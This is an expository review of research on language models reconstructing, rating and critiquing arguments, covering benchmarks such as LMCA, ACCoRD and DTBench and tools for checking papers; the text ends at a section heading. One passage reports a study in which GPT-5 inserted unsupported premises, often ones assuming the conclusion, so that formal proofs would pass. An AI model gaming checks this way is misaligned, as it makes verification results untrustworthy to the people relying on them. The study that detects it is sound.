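According to *Argunauts*, a reconstruction should be faithful to the text and make the argument as logical and plausible as possible. These aims usually conflict, which is the problem of charity again, and there is no agreed rule for balancing them. There is therefore no single correct reconstruction to grade against, although parts of a reconstruction can be checked.

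*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, including Betz, 2026) describes an engine that reconstructs arguments and checks the results. A language model looks for fallacies, reconstructs the argument and translates it into logic. A solver then tests validity and deletes any premise that no proof uses. The language model translates the formulas back into English, and a judge model checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of padding. If it fails, the engine starts again, using the judge's comments.

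One of their examples is the argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The engine's first reconstruction was valid, but it relied on the principle that if two practices both prevent this development and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge model rejected this principle as broader than anything the author had claimed, since it would also cover celibacy. The second reconstruction dropped the general principle and covered only contraception and abortion, and the judge accepted it.

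That version is closer to the text, but it is harder to criticize, because the usual way to test an analogy is to apply its principle to other cases. The solver also deleted the author's claim that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill, because the proof did not need it. A closer case makes the conclusion of an argument from analogy more probable, but it cannot make a valid proof more valid.

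Ryu and colleagues compared their engine with leading models of late 2025, each given a single prompt. To measure faithfulness, they had a judge model choose between each model's reconstruction and the engine's, so a 50 percent win rate would mean a tie.

| | Valid (%) | Preferred to the engine's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2, most reasoning | 80.8 | 48.8 |
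| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| Earlier engine | 100 | 21.4 |

The earlier engine comes from *ReviewScore* (2025), which used it on criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers. The engine sent every invalid reconstruction back for revision, so its perfect validity results from its design, as does the new engine's. It was also by far the least faithful system in the table, and it turned about four in five inductive arguments into deductive ones.

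Reasoning at length raised GPT-5.2's validity by 29 points and its faithfulness by less than 3. This would fit the idea that reasoning mostly helps with inference, but Claude's validity hardly changed, so the pattern may be specific to GPT-5.2. Letting a trained model reason for longer also differs from training it to reason. The faithfulness scores call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the engine and judged faithfulness. However, a human expert agreed with 89 percent of a sample of its verdicts, and two judge models from other companies also preferred the engine.

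Training a model to reconstruct arguments seems to help it with other argument tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the engine's reconstructions before training it for each of seven tests. The model scored 62.9 on judging legal arguments, up from 54.7 when it was trained for that test alone. The gain on a test of logical reasoning was smaller, from 84.5 to 85.4.

A model that has to produce a valid proof could also cheat by inventing a premise. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 short logic problems that the models had to translate into Lean. Cheating was rare when a model wrote the premises and the proof together. Even when told which answer to prove, the models usually reported failure if the premises did not support it.

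The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the model to keep its premises fixed in the second. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these additions assumed the conclusion. A program can catch this by comparing the two stages. R1 almost never changed its premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, so the two stages matched and a comparison would miss the error. In one of the single-stage runs, R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, and a judge model missed the change. A person reading the English beside the formula would probably have caught it.

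### Naming the fallacy

A validity test catches formal fallacies, such as concluding that it is snowing because it is cold and it is always cold when it snows. It does not catch informal fallacies, such as attacking the speaker or generalizing from one case, because adding a premise that links the stated reason to the conclusion can make those arguments valid.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on fallacies and other tasks. It has 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets, sorted into five groups. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, the best model overall, and the best open model, both with four worked examples in the prompt.

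| Group | A typical task | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Find the premises in a text | 0.597 | 0.527 |
| Perspective | Decide whether a claim is for or against a proposal | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| Quality | Pick the better of two arguments | 0.477 | 0.418 |
| Reasoning | Name a fallacy | 0.560 | 0.526 |
| Generation | Write a counterargument | 0.865 | 0.844 |

The first four rows use macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the cases that belong under each label without applying the label to cases that don't. A perfect score is 1. The last row measures how similar a model's text is in meaning to a reference text. Even the weakest model scored 0.789 there, so a high score in that row is little evidence that a model did well.

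Ajjour and colleagues break down the reasoning scores for three of the open models. The best of them reached 0.873 at spotting personal attacks and 0.908 at choosing which of two unstated assumptions connects a reason to a claim. The best score was 0.514 for identifying which of thirteen fallacies a sentence contained, and 0.126 for marking the fallacious passages in political debates.

The scoring explains part of the weakness. In the debates, only an exact match counted, so a model that found the right passage but included one extra word got no credit. The thirteen labels also overlap. One item is the argument that there must be objective rights and wrongs, because otherwise what could anyone say about torturing babies for fun? Its label in the dataset is appeal to emotion. Llama called it a false dilemma, on the grounds that it ignores other accounts of morality. That answer seems at least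 as good, but it got no credit.

When Ajjour and colleagues asked the reasoning model Qwen3-32b to think step by step, it ran out of tokens before answering 76 percent of the quality items and 78 percent of the reasoning items. In one printed example, it considered the correct fallacy early on, then kept considering others until it was cut off. The researchers had not adjusted the token limit for each model, and they gave every unfinished item a random label, so the drop in Qwen3-32b's reasoning score from 0.484 to 0.358 is poor evidence about its ability to judge arguments.

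Its quality score, however, rose from 0.394 to 0.430, even though three quarters of the labels were now random. Five of the nine quality tasks have two possible labels, three have three and one has six, so random guessing would score about 0.41 if the labels were evenly spread, which is not far below GPT-4.1's 0.477.

Human disagreement must account for some of this. One of the nine tasks uses the ratings by Wachsmuth and colleagues, in which all three experts agreed on fewer than half the texts on every dimension. No model can consistently match labels that experts cannot reproduce. But some of the problem comes from the models. When asked whether the first of two arguments was better or worse than the second, Mistral-22b answered "better" 89 percent of the time.

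GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and current models are much stronger in general. They may well be better at naming fallacies, but the labels could keep scores low on the quality tasks.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

People find it easier to pick the better of two arguments than to rate one on a scale, but the result is a heap of separate verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model turns them into a ranking. It gives each argument a strength γ, and the probability that argument i beats argument j is

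P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the verdicts most probable. Suppose argument A beat B in three comparisons out of four, and B beat C in two out of three. Then A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit exactly. The model also predicts that A would beat C six times out of seven, although nobody compared them.

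Ocampo and colleagues applied this to 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, using the choices of crowd workers and, separately, those of each of their twelve open models. The best model, Llama-70B, gave the same answer as the crowd worker ("A", "B" or "tie") 53 percent of the time. Random answers would have matched 36 percent of the time, and always giving the workers' most common answer would have matched 47 percent of the time.

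These percentages are a better guide than the model's kappa of 0.493. Random answers normally get a kappa of about 0, but in the researchers' calculation they scored 0.286, and the constant answer scored 0.427. On the usual scale, Llama-70B's agreement would look considerably weaker.

The rankings are more encouraging. Llama-70B's ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.12 for the constant answer. Combining many comparisons evidently revealed a real signal. Mistral-22b, which mostly answered "B" here, had a kappa of 0.38, which looks respectable, but its ranking correlation was slightly below zero.

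The models agreed with one another much more than with people. The rankings by Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at about 0.82. Either the two models share a standard that differs from the crowd workers', or they share the workers' standard and the workers applied it inconsistently. Only one worker judged each pair, so the data are not enough to tell which. Asking the models to think through the finer dimensions of quality before answering made no consistent difference.

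### Attacking and repairing definitions

Finding a counterexample requires more than matching a label, because the model must think of a case that the text does not mention. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested this with a game that philosophy students play. One copy of a model is given a definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", and describes a case that the definition wrongly includes or excludes. Another copy repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. They used 20 concepts, including friend, weed and lying, and ran 1,200 cycles with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6,000 with a mixture of three other models.

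Some counterexamples succeeded, and all five human raters accepted one about a stressed professional poker player, who may not be having any fun but is still playing a game. Other counterexamples failed, including one meant to refute a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away, but the raters replied that two miles can be close in the country.

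The raters, who were the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from early in the game. They accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent of the same counterexamples. Opus was too lenient by the raters' standards. In 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and an individual rater disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. The raters also often disagreed with one another (kappa between any two ranged from 0.10 to 0.38), but that does not explain the gap, because it would not make Opus the more lenient judge so consistently.

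Over all ten rounds, Opus judged 36 percent of its own counterexamples valid and 21 percent of those from the mixed models. Drucker and Mahowald treat these figures as upper bounds because Opus is a lenient judge. The rate for Opus's own counterexamples fell from 69 percent in the first round to between 17 and 30 percent in the last five.

A falling rate could mean that the definitions were improving, since a better definition has fewer counterexamples. The instructions also asked for a counterexample every time, so a model given a good definition had to produce a bad counterexample. But the definitions did not keep improving. In the mixed-model games, which ran for 50 rounds, Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped rising after the second round, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The repairs mostly added exceptions for special cases. Showing the models the earlier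 rounds did not help.

Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same rules, so it is unclear how much better philosophers would do over ten quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions of some concepts, such as causation, but they took decades and could stop when they had no good objection.

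## Rating arguments when the conclusion is contested

The people who judged Claude's counterexamples often disagreed, even though they only had to say whether a given example worked against a given definition. Larger questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, divide people more deeply, and nobody can grade a model's answers to them. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and at Anthropic have tried to avoid this problem by having models judge arguments rather than conclusions. Their central idea is that people who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on whether a given objection to it is good.

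*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could object that in cases like the trolley problem, people's moral judgments seem to depend on more than consequences. He could also object that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. A utilitarian and a critic can agree that the trolley objection is more central, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

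The researchers call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by argument. They point out that few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides usually recognize the same arguments as important. This agreement is only modest support, since people can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it succeeds.

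### One argument and two objections

The researchers' main dataset is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 texts that defend a position, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings of those objections. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the 951 objections in an earlier version.

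One of the positions is that a claim about what ought to be can easily follow from claims about what is, which has long been disputed. An example is this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises are supposed to be purely descriptive.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another objection is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first objection 0.9. It correctly described the premise as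 a report of a belief, but wrongly treated the "ought" inside that belief as introducing a moral claim.

### How the experts rate an objection

The raters follow a long rubric with seven scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
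| Correctness | What share of the objection is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | What share of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. Suppose a position offers two independent reasons, each with a 50 percent chance of establishing the conclusion, so that the conclusion is 75 percent likely. Refuting one reason would lower this to 50 percent, a fall of one third, so an objection to that reason has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection only half refutes the reason, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The rater starts from this product, then raises the overall score for insight or lowers it for errors and padding.

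Raters often can't tell how to divide the credit between the two scores. For example, the objection that a voting system fails a criterion that doesn't matter much could be a weak attack on the whole system or a strong attack on a minor feature. The researchers therefore compare only the product of the two scores when they check raters against one another.

Other rules cover common objections that only seem to make a point. "Most philosophers disagree" gets no credit for strength, and neither does a general complaint that the author has not justified the position. An objection also gets little credit if it states something anyone holding the position would already know, such as that a policy could have downsides.

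If a position has two equally plausible readings, an objection that refutes only one of them should score very low. In the preschool argument, the objection that a government would have to fund private tutors refutes only the strict reading of the premise about duty, so it would score badly if the loose reading is equally plausible. This rule gives raters a common answer to the problem of charity, but a teacher who wants students to write precisely might reasonably choose otherwise and give the tutor objection full marks.

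### What a correlation with the experts measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 when the model's ratings rise in a straight line with the experts', and 0 when the two have no such relation. Here is an invented example with four objections:

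| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | | |
| Lenient model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Model that confuses the best two | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The lenient model gives 0.5 to a worthless objection and still has a perfect correlation, because its scores are spaced the same way as the experts' scores. Its errors are larger on average than the other model's. Claude Opus 4.5 was lenient in the counterexample game, but this would not lower its correlation if it were equally lenient with every objection. Such uniform leniency hardly matters to someone deciding which of twenty objections to read first, though it matters more to someone asking whether an argument survives the objections to it.

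The researchers had reason to avoid measures that depend on the exact ratings, because a model gains a lot on them from knowing that most objections in the dataset are weak, which is not the skill the researchers wanted to test. The experts' average overall rating was a little over 0.3, and in 2025 only a few leading models had a smaller mean squared error than a rater who gives every objection that average.

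Human ratings also contain random error, so even an ideal rater would not reach 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal rater would score about 85. A model can score below 85 without being worse than a human expert. Suppose that each expert's rating is the ideal rating plus random error, and that the errors are about the same size for all experts and unrelated between them. If ideal ratings correlate at 0.85 with one expert's ratings, two experts' ratings correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. A model that scored 75 would then match an expert better than a second expert does.

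### How much depends on one rater

Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. There are only 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the objections (at least 782) have a single rating. A high LMCA score therefore mostly shows that a model can predict how one careful expert will apply a detailed rubric. That takes a good deal of skill at judging arguments. But if Cooper tends to undervalue some kind of objection, a model that also undervalues it will score higher than one that does not.

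The researchers tested her ratings on 52 objections to 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. Raters were supposed to change a rating only if they heard a good reason, not because others disagreed. By the end, almost all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, as the central idea predicts.

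Three disagreements remained large. In one of them, the position is that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated this objection 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling the comparison was. In another, the position is that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and the objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. The ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the author had already taken this right into account. (The third was about how to interpret a text.)

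Both examples are political arguments that depend heavily on how much weight one gives a value or an intuition. The researchers found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences of intuition, but they accept that other raters might have produced different results. Their raters belong to a small research community, and one of them, Lukas Finnveden, wrote Forethought's essay on AI for epistemics. A stronger test of the central idea would be to recruit committed supporters and opponents of, say, ethnic housing quotas and check whether they rate the same objections alike.

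Agreement reached after eight hours of discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who have not spoken. The researchers measured agreement without discussion as the average gap between two sets of ratings, with the overall score counting for half and the other scores for the rest. On the objections that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, his ratings were 0.139 away from her first ones, while those of GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, were 0.208 away. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. So the experts share a standard to some extent without discussion, and GPT-5 matched it less well.

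Some of Cooper's later corrections could favor the models, because she rechecked the ratings on which she and the strongest AI judges differed most. She would miss mistakes that the models shared, so her corrections will tend to move her ratings toward theirs. The effect may be small, because when she rechecked the 52 validation objections, she felt that looking again helped much more than seeing the models' judgments.

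Cooper and colleagues suspect that models could also score well by noticing who wrote an objection and how long it is. In the 2025 version of LMCA, the objections written by language models were disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used only human-written objections from LMCA to test models, which removes the difference between human and machine prose but not the difference in length.

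There is some evidence against the worry about style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a judge model fine-tuned on LMCA, also tested the open model Qwen 3.6-27B before that training. Rewording the objections hardly changed its ratings. It also overrated weak objections written by models, giving an average of 0.72 to 58 that had an expert rating of 0.1 or less, compared with 0.62 for equally weak objections written by people. Fluent machine prose seems to have raised its ratings, whereas the shortcut to a better score would have been to rate such prose lower. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers deliberately included in LMCA some model-written objections that AI judges had overrated.

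### Grading the objections that models write

Someone who wants an argument checked needs a model that can write good objections as well as recognize them. LMCA can help measure both abilities. Suppose experts have rated three objections to a position, and one model writes a fourth. A second model receives the rubric and the three rated objections, then rates the new one by the same standard. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate. They do not yet include this test in their index but hope to add one like it.

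The rated examples should make the second model less lenient, because they show what a weak objection to this particular position looks like. They help less with a new kind of objection. If the three rated objections to the preschool argument all attacked the studies, they would be little help in rating the objection that the money would do more good in primary schools. An unexpected objection like this may be the most valuable thing a model can offer, but the second model has to rely mostly on its own judgment to rate it.

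### Testing whether beliefs are consistent

The second benchmark, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), tests whether the probabilities or preference orderings a model gives in separate conversations are logically compatible. It does not depend on how experts rate arguments. Language models generated nearly 14,000 items of 18 types, which then went through automatic checks. The researchers approved 567 by hand, and only these count toward the index.

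Let A be the claim that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and B the claim that switching it off would be wrong. The model assigns A a probability of 0.4, and another copy of the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to A and B both being true. These answers are incompatible because A is true whenever A and B are both true, so the probability of both can't exceed the probability of A.

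*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 to explain why it is a fault for a model to rate "A and B" as more probable than A. In the argument, each probability is the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If a trader sells the model a ticket on "A and B" for 50 cents and buys a ticket on A from it for 40 cents, the model is down 10 cents.

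- If A and B are both true, each side pays the other $1, and the model has lost 10 cents.
- If A is true and B is false, only the model has to pay, and it has lost $1.10.
- If A is false, neither ticket pays, and the model has lost 10 cents.

A model that bets according to two inconsistent probabilities about simulated brains loses money whatever the truth is. The inconsistency proves that something is wrong with the model's beliefs even though the question has no answer key, but it doesn't show which of the two probabilities to change.

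Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and "A and B" a probability of 0.8 is consistent, and so is one that gives 0.02 and 0.01, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about how likely A is. A model that assigned probability 1 to every claim in some coherent ideology would also pass. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions by default, but they do not treat consistency as a sign of truth.

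The size of an inconsistency matters as well. A model that answers 0.40 and 0.41 breaks the same rule as one that answers 0.40 and 0.90, but only the second mistake would worry most users. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the probabilities that models give to statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For every model and topic, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs of statements tested were perfectly consistent, but the typical model's probabilities needed to change by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the topic, to become consistent.

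Better models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to follow the rule that a broad claim must be at least as probable as a specific claim that implies it. The paper warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall. It measured the probabilities models assign to their predictions, which may differ from the probabilities they state when asked. Still, the result is a reason to give consistency tests modest weight in any measure of reasoning.

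### Decision theory with an answer key

The third benchmark, DTBench, covers decisions in which a predictor accurately anticipates an agent's behavior or the agent deals with copies of itself. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

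Philosophers disagree about what to do. Under evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can still affect matters. The closed box already either contains the money or doesn't, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

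People disagree about which decision theory is right, but not about what each theory recommends. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 "capability" questions with objectively correct answers and 130 "attitude" questions, such as whether to take one box or both, which do not count toward the score. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked the answers independently. DTBench therefore tests whether a model can reason correctly about a contested subject, but it scores only questions with known answers, like those in the mathematics exams that reasoning models already do well on. A high score is weak evidence that a model has good judgment about which theory to accept.

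### The scores in August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three benchmarks, with a weight of 60 percent for LMCA and 20 percent each for ACCoRD and DTBench. Random guessing scores 0. The highest score that anyone could expect is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91

because only LMCA has a ceiling well below 100. On August 10, 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1).

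Opus 5's combined score of 73.6 doesn't show how well it judges arguments. With perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, it would need only 56 on LMCA to reach that total, and with lower scores on those two it would need more. The researchers say that the best models are still well below the ceiling on both LMCA and ACCoRD. They roughly estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling about a year later, but are very unsure about ACCoRD.

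Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of DTBench questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for guessing, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. Opus 5 answered any question in the index that Fable 5 refused. Of the three benchmarks, models came closest to the maximum score on DTBench, the one whose questions have an answer key. This fits the view that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked, but DTBench may also be the easiest of the three.

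Fable 5 scored lower on the index than Opus 5, although Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks. At two other companies, the model that led on many outside tests also did not have the company's highest index score. The index therefore seems to measure something that general benchmarks only partly capture.

### Whether reasoning training caused the rise

The scores of the companies' most capable models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of leveling off. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so RLVR is one possible explanation.

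But nearly everything else about the models improved in the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Even this difference is hard to attribute to RLVR, because companies give reasoning training to their strongest models, which differ from the others in many other ways. The Conceptual Reasoning Index also runs every model at its maximum effort, so newer models may do better partly because they can use more computation on each question.

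In older tests on LMCA, from 2025, Cooper and colleagues had models rate two objections to the same position and checked whether the ratings put the objections in the right order. The penalty for the wrong order was the gap between the human ratings. If the human ratings were 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the penalty was 0.7 for the wrong order and 0.35 for a tie. The table gives the average penalty for some of the models, so lower is better.

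| Model | Version from | Reasoning model | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | | | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | No | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 0.127 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 0.080 |

Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning models did better than the others, and o3 did clearly better than GPT-4.1, which came out in the same month. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, did at least as well as o1. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the order of those two is uncertain. Even so, a company could reach o1's level on this task without a reasoning mode.

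Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. No difference exceeded 0.015. Their best guess is that companies train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training does not generalize to conceptual questions.

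The comparison is weaker evidence for that guess than it looks. In six of the pairs, the two versions were the same model with a setting switched on or off, so both had the same training. The prompt also told every model to think step by step before rating, so the versions without extended thinking still reasoned in their answers. The test therefore mostly shows that extended thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning. The other four pairs compare separately released models, two pairs from the Qwen3 family and two from the French company Mistral. The reasoning model did slightly better in three of these pairs and slightly worse in the fourth, but all four differences are within the margin of error.

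Later results suggest that reasoning helps a stronger model somewhat. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it had to give a number immediately. For Qwen 3.6-27B the figures were 0.100 and 0.108. The test compared reasoning with almost no reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. It also doesn't show where Opus 4.8 learned to reason about philosophy. The model could have learned from human writing, practice on mathematics, or training on other tasks that Anthropic has not described.

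LMCA would be useful for comparing copies of one model with and without RLVR. Its separate scores could show whether RLVR improves a model's judgment of an objection's correctness more than its judgment of how much of the position the objection refutes.

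## Auditing research plans and contested empirical claims

The positions in LMCA are mostly philosophical or political. People who want an AI to check their work often have a data analysis, a study plan or conflicting evidence instead, and these call for different skills. Take the claim that preschool improves poor children's later schooling. If a study's abstract gives one percentage and its main table another, anyone can confirm the error. A plan to compare families who chose preschool with families who did not is harder to check, because the reviewer has to imagine what else might differ between them and decide whether it would ruin the study. It is harder still to read twenty conflicting studies and say how likely the claim is to be true.

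### Errors that anyone can confirm

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 published papers from ten fields with 91 known errors. The papers' authors had admitted every error in a correction, a retraction or a public reply. Each model received a paper's text and figures and had to list every error it could find, with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1 percent of the known errors, and 6.1 percent of its flags matched a known error. That works out to about 315 flags, just under four per paper, of which 19 were matches.

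Reasoning models were clearly better at finding errors in mathematics, but not in images. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6 percent of the errors in equations and proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4 percent, while the other models compared found less than 5 percent. Neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro found any of the duplicated images, though GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, found 44.4 percent of them. Of the 48 errors that a reader can find without the figures, DeepSeek-R1 found an average of 14.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3 found 1.9 percent. The two share a base model, so the gap is some evidence that R1's training helped it check other people's derivations, the part of auditing most similar to that training. But extended thinking made almost no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found 6.0 percent of all the errors with it and 5.8 percent without it.

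Scores like these go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes how Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most no longer held or had weakened considerably within 15 months of publication. SPOT is more than 15 months old, and newer models do much better on at least part of it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2 percent), and Google's Paper Assistant Tool, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7 percent).

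The tool splits a paper into sections by theme and gives more computing power to the difficult ones. A separate agent reviews each section with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges the reports and searches the web to remove invented references. In one paper, a single model call accepted a false claim about maps between operator spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

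Jayaram and colleagues' 90 percent detection rate can't be compared directly with SPOT's 21 percent a year earlier, because they left out the images on which o3 had failed and accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while SPOT graded more strictly. They also don't report how many of the tool's other flags were right.

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, and others reversed a trend. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2 percent. In the ordinary reviews, the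 models never caught a reversed trend, and they gave about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described the figures anyway. Current models would surely find more errors, but asking for verification is easy and probably still worth doing.

Human review is an imperfect standard too. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. People and models also miss different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on microbes and cancer, a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 caught one of the four, a miscalculated percentage, but also found three errors that the human had missed. Using both seems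 better than using either alone, at least where somebody has time to check the reported errors.

### How false alarms pile up

That time can be considerable, because when errors are rare, most flags are wrong even if the checker is good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers contain an error serious enough for a retraction. A checker catches 90 percent of these papers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It flags 18 bad papers and 98 sound ones, so 98 of its 116 flags, or 84 percent, are false alarms.

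In general, if b is the share of papers with a serious error, r the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 300 of the 1,000 papers had a serious error, the same checker would flag 270 flawed papers and 70 sound ones, and only 21 percent of its flags would be wrong. Precision measured on a collection of flawed papers is therefore weak evidence of how precise a tool will be on ordinary ones.

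Making the checker more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 20 bad papers, 83 percent of its flags would still be wrong. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1 percent of sound papers, it would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 18 correct flags, and a person could reasonably check them all.

Running a model many times makes the problem worse. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible issues per run and has a 10 percent chance of including the critical error. After ten runs, someone has to read through about 100 issues to find, on average, one that matters. If the runs are independent, there is also a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of them included the critical error.

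### What became of the flags

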